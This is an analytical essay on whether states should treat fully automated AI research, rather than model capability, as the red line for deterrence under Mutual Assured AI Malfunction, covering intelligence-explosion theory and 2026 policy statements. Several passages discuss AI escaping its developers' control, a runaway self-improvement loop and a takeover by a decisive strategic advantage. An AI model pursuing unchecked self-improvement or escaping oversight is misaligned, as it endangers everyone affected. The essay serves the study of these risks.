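# The Case for Treating Automated AI Research, Rather Than Model Capability, as the Trigger for Deterrence Between States

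## What the argument claims and what it is meant to decide

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) now use AI systems to do part of the research that goes into the next ones. This raises a question of military strategy: when should states threaten to disrupt a rival country's project that seems to be on its way to AI far beyond human ability? Some strategists think they should do so when a rival's system passes a test of ability. Others think they should do so when the rival hands AI research over entirely to large numbers of AI systems. The best-known source for this second view is *Superintelligence Strategy*, a March 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI.

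The choice of trigger affects what intelligence services look for, what a government warns its rivals against, and how far a company can automate its own research before another state treats that as a provocation. States may attack a project that threatened nobody if the trigger is set too early, or find that a rival is already too strong to stop if it is set too late.

### Deterrence and the job of a trigger

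To deter someone is to keep them from an act by making them expect that it will fail or do them more harm than good. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) describe deterrence as "shaping others' perception of risk to influence their behavior" in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics of the March paper. The standard example is nuclear mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which neither side strikes first because the other would survive long enough to destroy it in return.

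A trigger, which strategists also call a red line, is an event or activity that a state says or implies will lead it to act. A rival learns from it what to avoid, and the state's own officials know when they must make a decision.

How exact a trigger has to be is a matter of dispute. Hendrycks and Khoja think exactness is useful but optional. American generals, they note, have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and have never marked where "sufficiently" begins; no rival seems keen to find out. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, makes a similar point about Russian aircraft near NATO countries. Nobody has published the precise conduct that would get a jet or drone shot down, and Russia still holds back. (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence, AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive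 tasks.)

A trigger can still be too vague to work. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that a threat to act when a rival reaches "AGI", artificial general intelligence, would not shape anyone's expectations, because they regard the threshold as vacuous. But one of the researchers interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) observed that the more concrete a red line is, "the more decoupled it becomes" from the danger behind it. A cap on the number of chips, for example, is easy to state but may have little to do with what anyone fears. Automated research is appealing as a trigger partly because of the hope that outsiders could recognise it and that it is also closely tied to the danger. The interviewees disagreed about whether red lines for autonomous research would work at all.

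### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose a regime called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #49* describes the dilemma behind it. A state that builds superintelligence can undermine its rivals' security if it keeps control of it, and endangers every state if it loses control. Rivals therefore have reason to stop the project before it gets that far. Under MAIM, each state expects its rivals to disable its AI project if they find it intolerable, so it holds back or develops AI in ways they can accept.

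The threatened responses form an escalation ladder from covert sabotage through overt cyberattacks to physical attack as a last resort. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) treats deterrence as a promising alternative to an AI race, but warns that if projects became very resistant to sabotage and cyberattack, only the threat of missiles would remain, and the resulting balance would be dangerously unstable.

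Despite its similar name, MAIM relies on pre-emption, whereas MAD relies on retaliation after an attack. Under MAIM, a state disables a rival's AI project while it is still being built, before it has harmed anyone. The choice of trigger therefore matters much more than it does under MAD. A nuclear strike is a discrete and obvious event, whereas an AI project grows gradually inside a rival's data centres, and the deterring state has to judge from outside what the project is about to become.

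Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, breaks MAIM's prediction about how states will behave into three claims, taking the United States as the leader and China as the rival: China expects that an American monopoly on superintelligence would leave it almost powerless; given that, China takes action that delays American AI development by at least six months; and the United States then backs down instead of risking a world war. Delaney gives these claims probabilities of about 70%, 60% and 60%, which multiply to roughly 25%. The figures are personal judgements, and multiplying them assumes that the three claims are largely independent once each is conditioned on the last. Still, a careful and fairly sympathetic reader thinks the regime probably will not appear. Delaney also separates the forecast that states will act this way from the recommendation that they should.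 The question of triggers belongs mostly with the recommendation, so someone who doubts the forecast can still ask which trigger would be the least bad.

Iskander Rehman of the research organisation RAND and colleagues object that MAIM's threat may have little force, since a state that halts its AI programme to avoid sabotage loses about as much as one whose programme is wrecked. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that states can limit the threat to especially risky methods, such as fully automated research. A rival that complies gives up only those methods and can still train models, sell them and use them to help its own scientists. This seems to be the best practical reason for choosing an activity as the trigger, since it gives the rival an option besides surrendering or racing. It holds only as long as the remaining methods are good enough that giving up the forbidden ones does not feel like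 surrender.

### What counts as a recursion

*Superintelligence Strategy* defines an "intelligence recursion", or recursion for short, as "fully autonomous AI research and development". In a recursion, many AI systems together design the next generation, and people do none of the research. The paper distinguishes this from today's AI-assisted research, in which AI systems do part of the work and people do or direct the rest.

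The definition is clear at its two ends but less clear in the middle. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes disagreement even about the current use of AI in AI research. Some observers see it as the early stage of a self-improvement loop, while others find it about as remarkable as the move from paper to spreadsheets. Delaney calls recursion a "quite fuzzy and continuous" red line, and worries that a state could approach it in steps too small for any one of them to provoke a response.

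Much confusion about the trigger comes from conflating three things: a model's general capability, its ability to do AI research, and whether anyone is using it for AI research at scale.

General capability means breadth and depth across many kinds of thinking. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and score models on ten equally weighted abilities drawn from human intelligence testing. GPT-4, released by OpenAI in 2023, scored 27%, and its 2025 successor GPT-5 scored 57%, with zero for storing new long-term memories. A fifth of the total goes to seeing and hearing, which matter little for tuning a training run. A model could therefore become very good at AI research while scoring well short of 100%, and Hendrycks and colleagues say the score does not directly predict automation.

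Research-automation capability is the narrower ability of a model to do AI research unaided, which includes finding and ranking ideas, designing and running experiments, and interpreting the results. A developer can test for it, at least in part, by giving a model research tasks to do and comparing its work with that of human experts.

Automated AI research is an activity, and testing a model's capability cannot establish whether it is happening. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) treats capability tests as leading indicators of whether AI *could* take over research. To measure how far it *has* done so, the paper proposes tracking facts about the organisation: how researchers spend their time, how many researchers there are, what share of the money goes to computing instead of wages, and what the computers are doing. It also cautions that good benchmark results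 may not carry over into productivity, because fitting a tool into real work brings its own difficulties.

Suppose two countries have the same model, which can do first-rate AI research. The first country rents it out to businesses and lets its scientists consult it. The second runs 10,000 copies (the number *Superintelligence Strategy* uses in its illustration) day and night to design a successor. The two countries' models would score the same on every capability test, even though only the second country is conducting a recursion.

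Published work often blurs the distinction between being able to automate AI research and actually doing so. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), for instance, applies the phrase "recursive self-improvement" to systems that are *capable* of automating all or nearly all of AI research. By that definition, a state crosses the line when it trains such a model, even if it never uses it. The difference may matter little to a forecaster, but it could matter to a government deciding whether to attack, because a rival may have a dangerous tool without using it.

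### The argument in four premises

With those terms in place, the case for recursion as the leading trigger comes down to four premises and a conclusion.

1. Full automation of AI research closes a loop. AI systems produce better AI systems, which do better research in turn, and progress speeds up.
2. The speed-up can turn a modest lead into a decisive advantage, meaning a lead large enough for one state to impose its will on all its rivals.
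3. This happens too fast for rivals to catch up by their own research, yet slowly enough for them to notice and stop it.
4. Measures of model capability reveal the danger later than the start of a recursion does, or less reliably.

Conclusion: among the possible triggers for deterrence between states, recursion should rank first.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) give the fullest recent account of the loop and its consequences in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* The paper's co-authors include the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. In the loop they describe, AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce as they get better and faster at research, and that workforce builds better systems, which enlarge it again. They call the evidence for a resulting explosion preliminary and sometimes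 mixed. Diminishing returns, limits on computing power and data, tasks that resist automation and processes that simply take time could slow the loop.

They write that a state could use such an explosion to make a modest lead in military research or operations decisive, for example in cyberspace, and that the prospect could tempt rivals into pre-emptive action. Hendrycks and Khoja rely on the same step from a lead to dominance when they answer a factual objection from Delaney and Peter Wildeford, who pointed out that the United States and China are probably only months apart in AI, which makes it hard to see how either could dominate the other. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a gap of months is small only while both sides move at similar speeds, and that a state that started a recursion could pull away. The argument needs premise 2 because, without it, the present closeness of the race would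 be a reason for calm.

The argument works only if the take-off is neither too fast nor too slow. Delaney writes that China may be caught unawares if it is too fast, and that the United States may never gain a decisive advantage if it is too slow. David Abecassis, another critic, thinks a recursion could be over in days or weeks, which would make the red line useless. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that in most projections it takes months to years. The whole argument is awkward to defend because evidence that the loop runs faster makes a decisive lead more plausible but also leaves rivals less time to prevent one.

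Premise 4 makes sense only as a claim about the measures that rival governments will actually have. A model must be able to do AI research before anyone can run a recursion with it, so a perfect test of that ability would give warning before the recursion began. But rival governments may rely on tests of general ability, which could reveal the danger only after most of the recursion has happened, or they may never see the results for a model that its developer keeps in-house. Better testing or more openness could therefore make the premise false.

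Premise 4 is also the only premise that compares possible triggers. If the other three are true, a recursion is dangerous and rivals could act in time, which is enough to make it a sensible trigger. To show that it is the best one, the argument must also show that the alternatives are worse, and premise 4 covers only alternatives based on capability. The four premises don't rule out other triggers, such as the construction of unusually large data centres.

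### How far the texts state the ranking

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang never set out the argument in this form, and the full ranking is partly a reconstruction. *Superintelligence Strategy* directs deterrence at the broad class of "destabilizing" AI projects, those that rivals believe could upset the balance of power or escape their developer's control. An appendix lists fully autonomous AI research as one of three critical capabilities, beside cyberattack and virology, but doesn't rank it first. The appendix calls this research a capability, while the paper elsewhere defines it as something people do with AI systems, so the founding text is also ambiguous about whether it means an ability or an activity.

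In reply to critics who complained that MAIM has no red lines, Hendrycks and Khoja write that the earlier paper presents recursion as "a specific activity worth deterring". They call it the most plausible path to AI dominance. They write that disruption "would clearly be warranted" if a huge fleet of AIs in a rival state were engineering the next generation on its own. They add that the state running the recursion might lose control of the result, so even its allies would have cause to worry. These remarks come close to ranking recursion first among activities to deter, since no other activity in the essay gets comparable treatment.

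Hendrycks and Khoja present recursion only as an example of a risky pathway, and they allow that it might prove "too close to ASI to serve as a viable redline". In that case, they say, the inspection and transparency measures that MAIM calls for could help states commit to other red lines, drawn earlier and with wider safety margins. Their only explicit objection to a capability threshold, in the remark about "AGI", is that it is empty. They do not say that such a threshold would provide warning too late, and this half of premise 4 has the least support in their essay.

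In the conclusion of *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang narrow the target further. They accept that a recursion might one day go ahead, provided that it is slow and several states supervise it, so they want to deter only a recursion that one state runs alone and at speed. This makes the position more reasonable, since it does not forbid automated research forever, but it also makes the trigger harder to apply. An outside government would have to establish how fast the work is going and who is overseeing it, as well as whether AI systems are doing all of it.

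Chan and Winter, in the more recent of the two papers, leave the matter open. One of their proposals for reducing the risk of war is that countries clarify "whether and how" they would deter others from "scale-ups of automated AI R&D". Like Hendrycks and Khoja, they refer to an activity, but a scale-up is a matter of degree and can begin long before AI research stops involving human researchers.

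## How a theory of self-improving machines became national security strategy

The feedback loop in the first premise was first described about sixty years before the proposal to deter states from starting it. The early descriptions were predictions about machines and did not involve rival governments. Later writers added a timetable, then an account of how fast the loop would run and who would fall behind, and finally a threat against states that try to start it. Each addition brought new assumptions, and the case for deterrence depends on most of them.

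### The loop and the forecast

In 1951 the mathematician Alan Turing gave a lecture called *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*. He expected that once machines had begun to think, "it would not take long to outstrip our feeble powers". Because they would not die and could sharpen their wits by talking to each other, he thought people should expect them to take control at some stage. Turing described machines improving their own thinking through conversation, but he did not suggest that they would design better machines.

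I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on German codes during the Second World War, described how machines could improve on their own design in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses every intellectual activity of any person, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, and these could design better ones still. He called this an "intelligence explosion". Good wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, as long as it was docile enough to tell them how to control it.

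This argument takes up only a few sentences of the paper. Much of the rest concerns how brains store memory and meaning, because Good thought that nobody could build such a machine without a much better understanding of the brain, or of thought itself. Good shows that a better machine can follow, but not how much better it will be or how soon it will arrive. If each improvement were half as large as the one before, even an endless series of improvements would add up to only twice the first.

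Good also has the intelligence explosion start with a machine that is better than people at everything, although a machine that was better only at designing machines would be enough. His starting point is therefore a threshold of general capability, the kind that supporters of the recursion trigger now want to replace.

In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) told a NASA-sponsored symposium that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. Good had already guessed that an ultraintelligent machine would probably arrive before the end of the twentieth century, but Vinge put far more emphasis on timing and said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

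Vinge also argued that even if every government understood and feared the danger, advances in automation give such a competitive advantage, both economic and military, that forbidding them "merely assures that someone else will get them first". This is true of a ban that applies only within one country. The deterrence proposal can be read as an attempt to answer Vinge, because it gives each state a way to limit the others without a treaty or a world government.

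### Whether one project could pull ahead

The next step came from a debate in late 2008 between Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had co-founded an institute to study advanced AI, and the economist Robin Hanson on *Overcoming Bias*, a blog they both wrote for. People call it the "AI-Foom debate", after a word for a sudden runaway.

Yudkowsky had in mind a "seed AI", a single program able to understand and rewrite its own code. In a typical version of the story, from LessWrong Wiki's *Intelligence explosion*, an AI gains enormous computing power, uses it to consider hundreds of alternative decision algorithms and computing structures, and goes abruptly from near-human ability to superintelligence. Yudkowsky compared the process to the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. A nuclear chain reaction dies away if each fission sets off fewer than one other on average, but grows if the average is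 even slightly above one. Self-improvement could likewise look unimpressive for years and then take off once each improvement led to more than one further improvement on average.

Hanson accepted that machines might speed up economic growth enormously, but doubted that one project would leave the rest of the world behind. Earlier accelerations, such as farming and industry, had spread well beyond the groups that began them. Hanson expected progress in AI to depend on many small pieces of knowledge, which developers could trade and copy, so a project working alone would be at a disadvantage.

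Whether the loop matters strategically depends on who is right. If Hanson is, growth could be explosive everywhere without any state being able to dominate the others. The race has so far looked more like Hanson's picture than Yudkowsky's, with several companies in two countries close together and learning from each other's work. The deterrence argument holds only if this changes once research is automated. It might, because ideas now leak partly through researchers who publish papers and move between employers, and a laboratory whose researchers are all AI systems could stop both. But a rival could still close the gap by stealing models and code or by making the same discoveries independently.

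*Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (Yudkowsky, 2013) treats the dispute as one about the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", in which a mind uses each gain in its intelligence to look for the next. Whether an explosion follows depends on how large each gain is compared with the one before. Yudkowsky draws some of his evidence from human evolution. Our ancestors' brains kept growing for millions of years, which he takes as a sign that extra brainpower did not run into steeply diminishing returns.

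The evidence from evolution is weak. As Yudkowsky recognises, only a species that became intelligent can look back on its own history, so that history may make intelligence look easier to evolve than it usually is. Natural selection is also very different from computer engineering. Yudkowsky describes the whole subject as an open problem, and the paper's main contribution was to state the problem in terms that others could later turn into growth equations and try to measure.

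Yudkowsky also discusses, as a separate question, whether an explosion would be "local", meaning confined to one project, or spread across many. The deterrence argument keeps this separation in its first two premises. Someone can believe that automated research will speed itself up and still doubt that one country will keep the benefits.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom connected the two questions in the 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Bostrom called the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence a takeoff, which could be fast (minutes to days), moderate (months or years), or slow (decades or more). Bostrom said a project has a "decisive strategic advantage" if its lead would let it take control of the world. Whether it gets one depends largely on how long the takeoff lasts compared with the gap between the leader and the runner-up.

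Bostrom inferred from past technology races that the gap between the leader and the runner-up would usually be between a few months and a few years. The Soviet Union, for example, tested an atomic bomb in 1949, four years after the United States. If the runner-up is six months behind and the takeoff lasts a week, the leader will finish before its rival begins. If the takeoff lasts twenty years, both will be improving for nearly all of that period, and the runner-up will have plenty of time to copy what works.

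Bostrom thought that in a moderate takeoff, the leader might or might not pull too far ahead for its rivals to catch up. Hendrycks and Khoja answer the objection that a recursion would be over too soon to stop by relying on projections that it would take months to years. That is the range of a moderate takeoff, so Bostrom's comparison does not settle whether the leader would pull out of reach.

### From a reason to race to a reason to deter

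States were not the main actors in most of this literature. The winner in Bostrom's book might be a company, a government or the AI system itself. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, turned the theory into an argument about American power in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay published in June 2024.

Aschenbrenner's loop starts when AI systems can do the work of an AI researcher. A developer could then run the equivalent of many millions of researchers on its chips, and they might achieve a decade of progress in algorithms within a year. He expected the resulting superintelligence to give its owner an overwhelming military advantage. A lead of even a year or two might matter as much as the American-led coalition's technological edge over Iraq in 1991.

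The essay concludes that the United States must get there first. Aschenbrenner argued that American laboratories should guard their secrets much better against Chinese spies, and he expected the government to take charge of the effort before the end of the decade. He also thought a comfortable lead would help with safety, because a lead of two years, unlike one of two months, would let a country slow down during the explosion and check that its systems were under control.

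In November 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a race to AGI the first of its annual recommendations. It asked Congress to establish and fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI, which it defined as systems at least as good as people in every area of thought. Like Good, the commission specified a capability, and it did not make self-improvement a condition. Its recommendations do not bind the government, but this one showed that the idea of racing to build a transformative machine had reached official Washington.

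*Superintelligence Strategy* appeared four months later. Hendrycks and colleagues cite Turing and Good and accept much the same loop as Aschenbrenner, but they recommend a different policy because they expect rivals to behave differently. If everyone can see that a lead may become decisive, the country that is behind has a reason to act while it still can. They oppose a Manhattan Project for superintelligence because they think it assumes that rivals will accept permanent inferiority rather than try to prevent it.

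The argument draws on two cases from the early nuclear age. Bertrand Russell, ordinarily a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union, and in the early 1960s the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. These cases show that fear of a rival's rise can lead reasonable people to contemplate an attack, but both times governments held back and the rival got the bomb. Advocates of a policy that relies on the threat of preventive action therefore have to explain why leaders would be more willing to act against data centres.

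*Superintelligence Strategy* replaces the older theory's single self-editing machine with a population of AI systems, and it treats the start of the loop as something to act on as well as predict.

The first change, from a single program to a population of AIs, owes a good deal to Aschenbrenner, whose automated researchers also work in enormous numbers. It matters for deterrence because a seed AI would give a foreign government very little to find. The decisive event might be one program rewriting itself on one computer over a weekend. Hendrycks and colleagues instead describe steering "a population of rapidly evolving AIs", and thousands of AI researchers need chips, electricity and buildings, as well as time to run experiments and train each successor. That gives foreign governments something to detect and sabotage. Dependence on physical resources could also slow the process, so the version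 of the loop that is easiest to deter is probably less explosive than Yudkowsky's.

A population of AI models can also improve without any member understanding itself. Copies of one model can divide the work of designing a different model, much as engineers divide the work on an aircraft. The loop is still usually called "recursive self-improvement" (RSI), which is slightly misleading because the improved system is a successor to the models that designed it.

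The second change requires the theory to be more precise. Vinge's forecast was useful even with a 25-year window, but a trigger has to be clear enough for two hostile governments to have roughly the same idea of what would set it off. An "intelligence explosion" is a poor candidate because it is a rate of progress that people might recognise only after it had been under way for some time. Full automation of research at least marks a starting point. But a government that misidentifies that point risks more than the credibility a forecaster would lose, because it may attack a country that was doing nothing unusual.

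A state that expects an attack when it removes its last human researchers can also evade the trigger by keeping a few of them on for appearances or spreading the work over several sites. Hendrycks and colleagues seem aware of this difficulty, and by their account it is harder to decide when to carry out the threat than to carry it out. In a comparison of technical and political tasks, they class preparing cyberattacks on data centres as a "tame" problem, one with clear limits and a clear test of success. They class defining escalation thresholds and watching rival projects as "wicked" problems, which are open-ended and tend to produce new difficulties when someone tries to solve them.

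Yudkowsky had already proposed that states use force to stop AI development in a March 2023 essay in *Time*. He called for a worldwide halt to large training runs and wrote that countries should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike, even at some risk of war. His trigger was large-scale unauthorised computing, whatever the computers were doing. The later proposal is more permissive because it lets states train large models as long as people still do part of the research.

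### The scientists' red line

In March 2024, a separate group of Chinese and Western scientists, meeting in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, called for limits on AI self-improvement for a different purpose. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, were among those who signed the resulting statement. One of its red lines was that no AI system should be able to copy or improve itself "without explicit human approval and assistance". The rule also covers making new AI systems of similar or greater ability, so it would apply to many AIs designing a successor as well as to a seed AI.

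The rule requires human "assistance" as well as approval, so a fully automated research programme would cross the line even if a government ordered it. Taken literally, the rule forbids what *Superintelligence Strategy* called a recursion a year later.

The scientists were mainly worried about people losing control of AI, and their rule applies to every developer, including those in their own countries. They asked for international coordination and better ways to test systems, but did not propose that one state sabotage another. Under MAIM, even a recursion that its owner fully controls counts as a threat. The red line shows that leading scientists in both countries could agree on the activity to avoid, but it is much weaker evidence that they or their governments would accept an attack as the penalty.

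A more recent Chinese proposal leaves out the part about assistance. Fang Binxing of the Chinese Academy of Engineering proposed four limits on AI at a conference on 20 November 2026, according to *如何给智能体划边界？* ("How should we draw boundaries for agents?"), Song's (2026) report for the Guangming news site. Under these limits, AI may improve itself but may not approve its own evolution, and it may use resources but may not set up a self-directed loop of expansion. Recursive self-improvement that officials had authorised might satisfy the first of these rules, but the authorisation would not make a rival state any more secure.

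Another Chinese proposal comes much closer to the distinction behind the recursion trigger. An *Economic Observer* commentary, which appeared in July as Huxiu's *递归自我改进(RSI)成为AI界新焦点* (2026) ("Recursive self-improvement becomes the AI world's new focus"), traces the idea from Good through Yudkowsky to Bostrom. It criticises plans from OpenAI and Anthropic for basing regulation on model capability and catastrophic risk without breaking the loop itself into parts. In its place, the commentary recommends five levels of regulation:

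| Level | What AI does | What the regulator requires |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ordinary help with research | Nothing extra |
| 2 | Optimises towards a fixed goal | Isolation and logs |
| 3 | Forms hypotheses and changes a system's structure | Limits on resources and access, and outside tests |
| 4 | Does most of the research process | A special licence and continuous audits |
| 5 | Carries out the complete loop | No unsupervised development; joint international assessment of every experiment |

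The fourth level would put a developer under close supervision before it reached full automation, whereas a trigger set at recursion alone would not. But these are rules for regulators, and they depend on the developer letting inspectors in. They don't cover what a foreign government should do if it is denied access.

### Warnings from the industry in 2026

By the middle of 2026, the companies building AI were saying that recursive self-improvement could come soon. In June, the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published *When AI Builds Itself*, which drew on internal data about how much of the company's research its Claude models were doing. *China races against US for AI's holy grail* (Chow, 2026) reported that Anthropic believed its Mythos model was getting closer to recursive self-improvement, and that Chinese developers were trying to catch up.

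Anthropic also called for a coordinated global slowdown, according to Xu Liang's Huxiu article *RSI递归自进化* (2026) ("RSI: recursive self-evolution"). The article considers this harder than nuclear arms control, because developers can conceal training and have a strong incentive to cheat. Both problems would also complicate deterrence, because a state cannot punish recursive self-improvement it has not noticed, and the rewards for starting it in secret are greatest when everyone else is holding back.

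On 28 July more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the United States government to support an international effort to develop tools that would let countries "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Like the recursion trigger, their proposal focuses on controlling the automation of research. But they want countries to cooperate on ways to slow it down, whereas MAIM relies on threats against whoever starts it. Tools that let countries verify each other's pace would help both approaches.

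The signatories have first-hand knowledge of the work, which gives their concern some weight, but a letter of opinion does not show how fast the loop would run. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, took up the call to pace the frontier in September and later proposed a waiting period before much stronger models help to build their successors. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk supported the September call. The columnist Catherine Thorbecke called the slogan "incredibly hollow" in *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (The Straits Times, 2026). Thorbecke wrote that China had rebuffed what it saw as American "fearmongering", and that Beijing was more immediately worried about people using AI to tear society apart.

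The question about returns that Yudkowsky had left open in 2013 was still unsettled, even though industry leaders had made recursive self-improvement a respectable subject for governments. Later the same month, Naam (2026) set out a sceptic's view in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published on the economist Noah Smith's blog after a long private debate with Smith.

### What Beijing and Washington have said

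China's official language on AI shifted in November, when *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's leading theory journal, carried an article on AI governance under the name Qing Yuan. The article, *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to meet the practical challenges of global AI governance") (Qing Yuan, 2026), warns that AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations during an "intelligence explosion", which might threaten human survival. It adds that advanced agents already show signs of continuous self-evolution, and that the limits of their abilities are hard to predict with traditional methods of technical assessment.

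This last remark is close to the fourth premise of the deterrence argument, that capability tests probably do not give enough warning. But Qing Yuan does not propose watching for automated research instead. The article calls for "red lines" that nobody may cross but never defines one. It recommends that countries build trust by cooperating on less sensitive subjects, such as climate warnings and public health. It also opposes putting one country's security above another's, which seems to rule out a doctrine of sabotaging foreign data centres.

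Readers disagree about how significant the article is. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) cites the China analyst Matt Sheehan, who considers its language on existential risk the strongest to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. Others may read the article as the journal's own opinion rather than a change of policy, and the Chinese phrase can also mean a looser "burst" of intelligence. The article does not call for slower development, and Chinese companies are openly pursuing recursive self-improvement. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea".

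The two governments had been discussing advanced AI for months by then. In May, during President Donald Trump's state visit to Beijing, they agreed to establish shared guardrails for advanced models, according to MLex's *US, China agree on AI safeguards for advanced models* (2026). In September they agreed to set up a channel on AI safety. The White House announced that both leaders would use the term "super intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*) and that a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). The new term suggests that the leaders had more than ordinary software in mind, but it covers the whole technology and so does not separate dangerous research from the rest.

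Trump and President Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. According to the Chinese account, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* ("Xi Jinping meets US President Trump") (Yang and Wang, 2026), Xi called on the two countries to coordinate against AI safety risks and keep AI under human control at all times. In the same account, Trump named superintelligence, farm products and energy as areas for closer cooperation. jacquesthibs quotes Trump telling reporters the next day that the two sides would "do some joint guardrails".

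The clearest reported commitment concerned the use of AI in war. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said Trump and Xi both wanted people always to take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Neither side has explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). A country could follow such a rule and still run a recursion, because the rule covers military decisions and doesn't restrict the use of AI to design the next model.

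Strategists outside government have proposed recursion as a trigger for action against another state, but no government appears to have publicly adopted it. The American and Chinese statements of 2026 neither define which automated research would count as a provocation nor threaten to disrupt it. The phrases "human control" and "guardrails" could one day cover the subject, but a rival could not tell from them which research to avoid. Officials may have given warnings in private, and these could still deter the people who know about them.

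## How automated research could speed itself up

A fully automated research programme could keep getting faster, or it could start with a burst of progress and then slow down, depending on the returns that Yudkowsky left unmeasured. To find out which is more likely, economists and AI forecasters have taken an equation from the study of ordinary research and fitted it to the history of software. Their results slightly favour a loop that speeds up, but they depend on assumptions about experiments that nobody has managed to check.

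### One turn of the loop

If AI systems could do all of a company's research, they could speed up that research without more chips. They would look for better algorithms, meaning better methods of training and running models. If they found a way to run the current model with half the computing, the same chips could run twice as many copies to look for the next improvement. If they found a way to train models with less computing, the company could use the same chips to train a more capable model, whose copies would do better research. Chan, Winter and colleagues concentrate on this software loop because a better model can start work almost at once, whereas better hardware usually takes years of manufacturing and construction.

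AI has already produced small gains of this kind. AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that searches for algorithms, found changes that cut the training time of language models by 1%, as Whitfill and Wu (2025) mention in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* A gain of that size adds hardly any extra researchers, so the loop becomes important only if a great many such gains accumulate or the gains become much larger.

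In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues imagine 10,000 copies of an AI that does world-class research at 100 times human pace. At face value, that is the labour of a million researchers, while a leading company employs a few thousand. Yet they consider an overall speed-up of only tenfold, which would still fit a decade of AI development into a year. They present this figure as cautious but do not derive it, so the reader has to work out why so much labour would not speed up research more.

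AI researchers probably wouldn't be in short supply. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens (the fragments of text that language models produce) a day, and that a model uses roughly half a million tokens on a task that would take a person one working day. That implies the equivalent of 20 million researchers, or between 2 million and 200 million allowing for error. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems would cost about as much to run as today's, which may be optimistic, but even the low end is twice the workforce in the illustration.

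The tenfold speed-up makes most sense as a guess about how much experiments would hold research back. A team of today's size that thought 100 times faster, and never had to wait for anything, would do a century of research in a year. Adding more copies should not slow it down, so duplicated work, though it would waste some labour, cannot explain a speed-up below a hundredfold. Something other than thinking must limit the team, most obviously experiments, which need chips, and training runs, which take weeks or months however clever the researchers are. If a tenth of a project's time now goes on runs that nobody can shorten, even infinitely fast thinking would make the project only ten times faster.

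### The growth equation

Most analyses start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to describe how research produces growth:

growth rate of A = k × R^λ × A^(−β)

- A is software efficiency, the amount of useful AI work that a company gets from a given amount of computing.
- R is research input, the effective number of researchers at work.
- k is a constant that sets the overall scale.
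- λ (lambda) measures how well researchers add up. At 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. At 0.5 they make it only about 1.4 times as fast, because they get in each other's way.
- β (beta) measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. At 0.5, each doubling of A cuts the growth rate by about 30% unless research input rises.

In farming or chipmaking, the researchers come from outside the equation. As ideas get harder to find, the last term shrinks, and an industry has to keep hiring if it wants to keep growing at the same rate. Full automation ties R to A. On fixed chips, twice the efficiency means twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A and the equation becomes

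growth rate of A = K × A^(λ − β)

where K is another constant. Each doubling of A now affects the growth rate in two ways: the extra researchers multiply it by 2^λ, and the growing scarcity of ideas divides it by 2^β. Progress speeds up if λ is larger than β, or in other words if the ratio r = λ/β is above 1. Economists call r the returns to research. It is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles. At exactly 1, growth continues at a steady rate. Below 1, efficiency still rises but the growth rate falls.

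Full automation therefore doesn't guarantee the explosion that Good expected, as Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. A company can automate all its research and still see progress slow if the difficulty of finding new ideas grows faster than its AI workforce.

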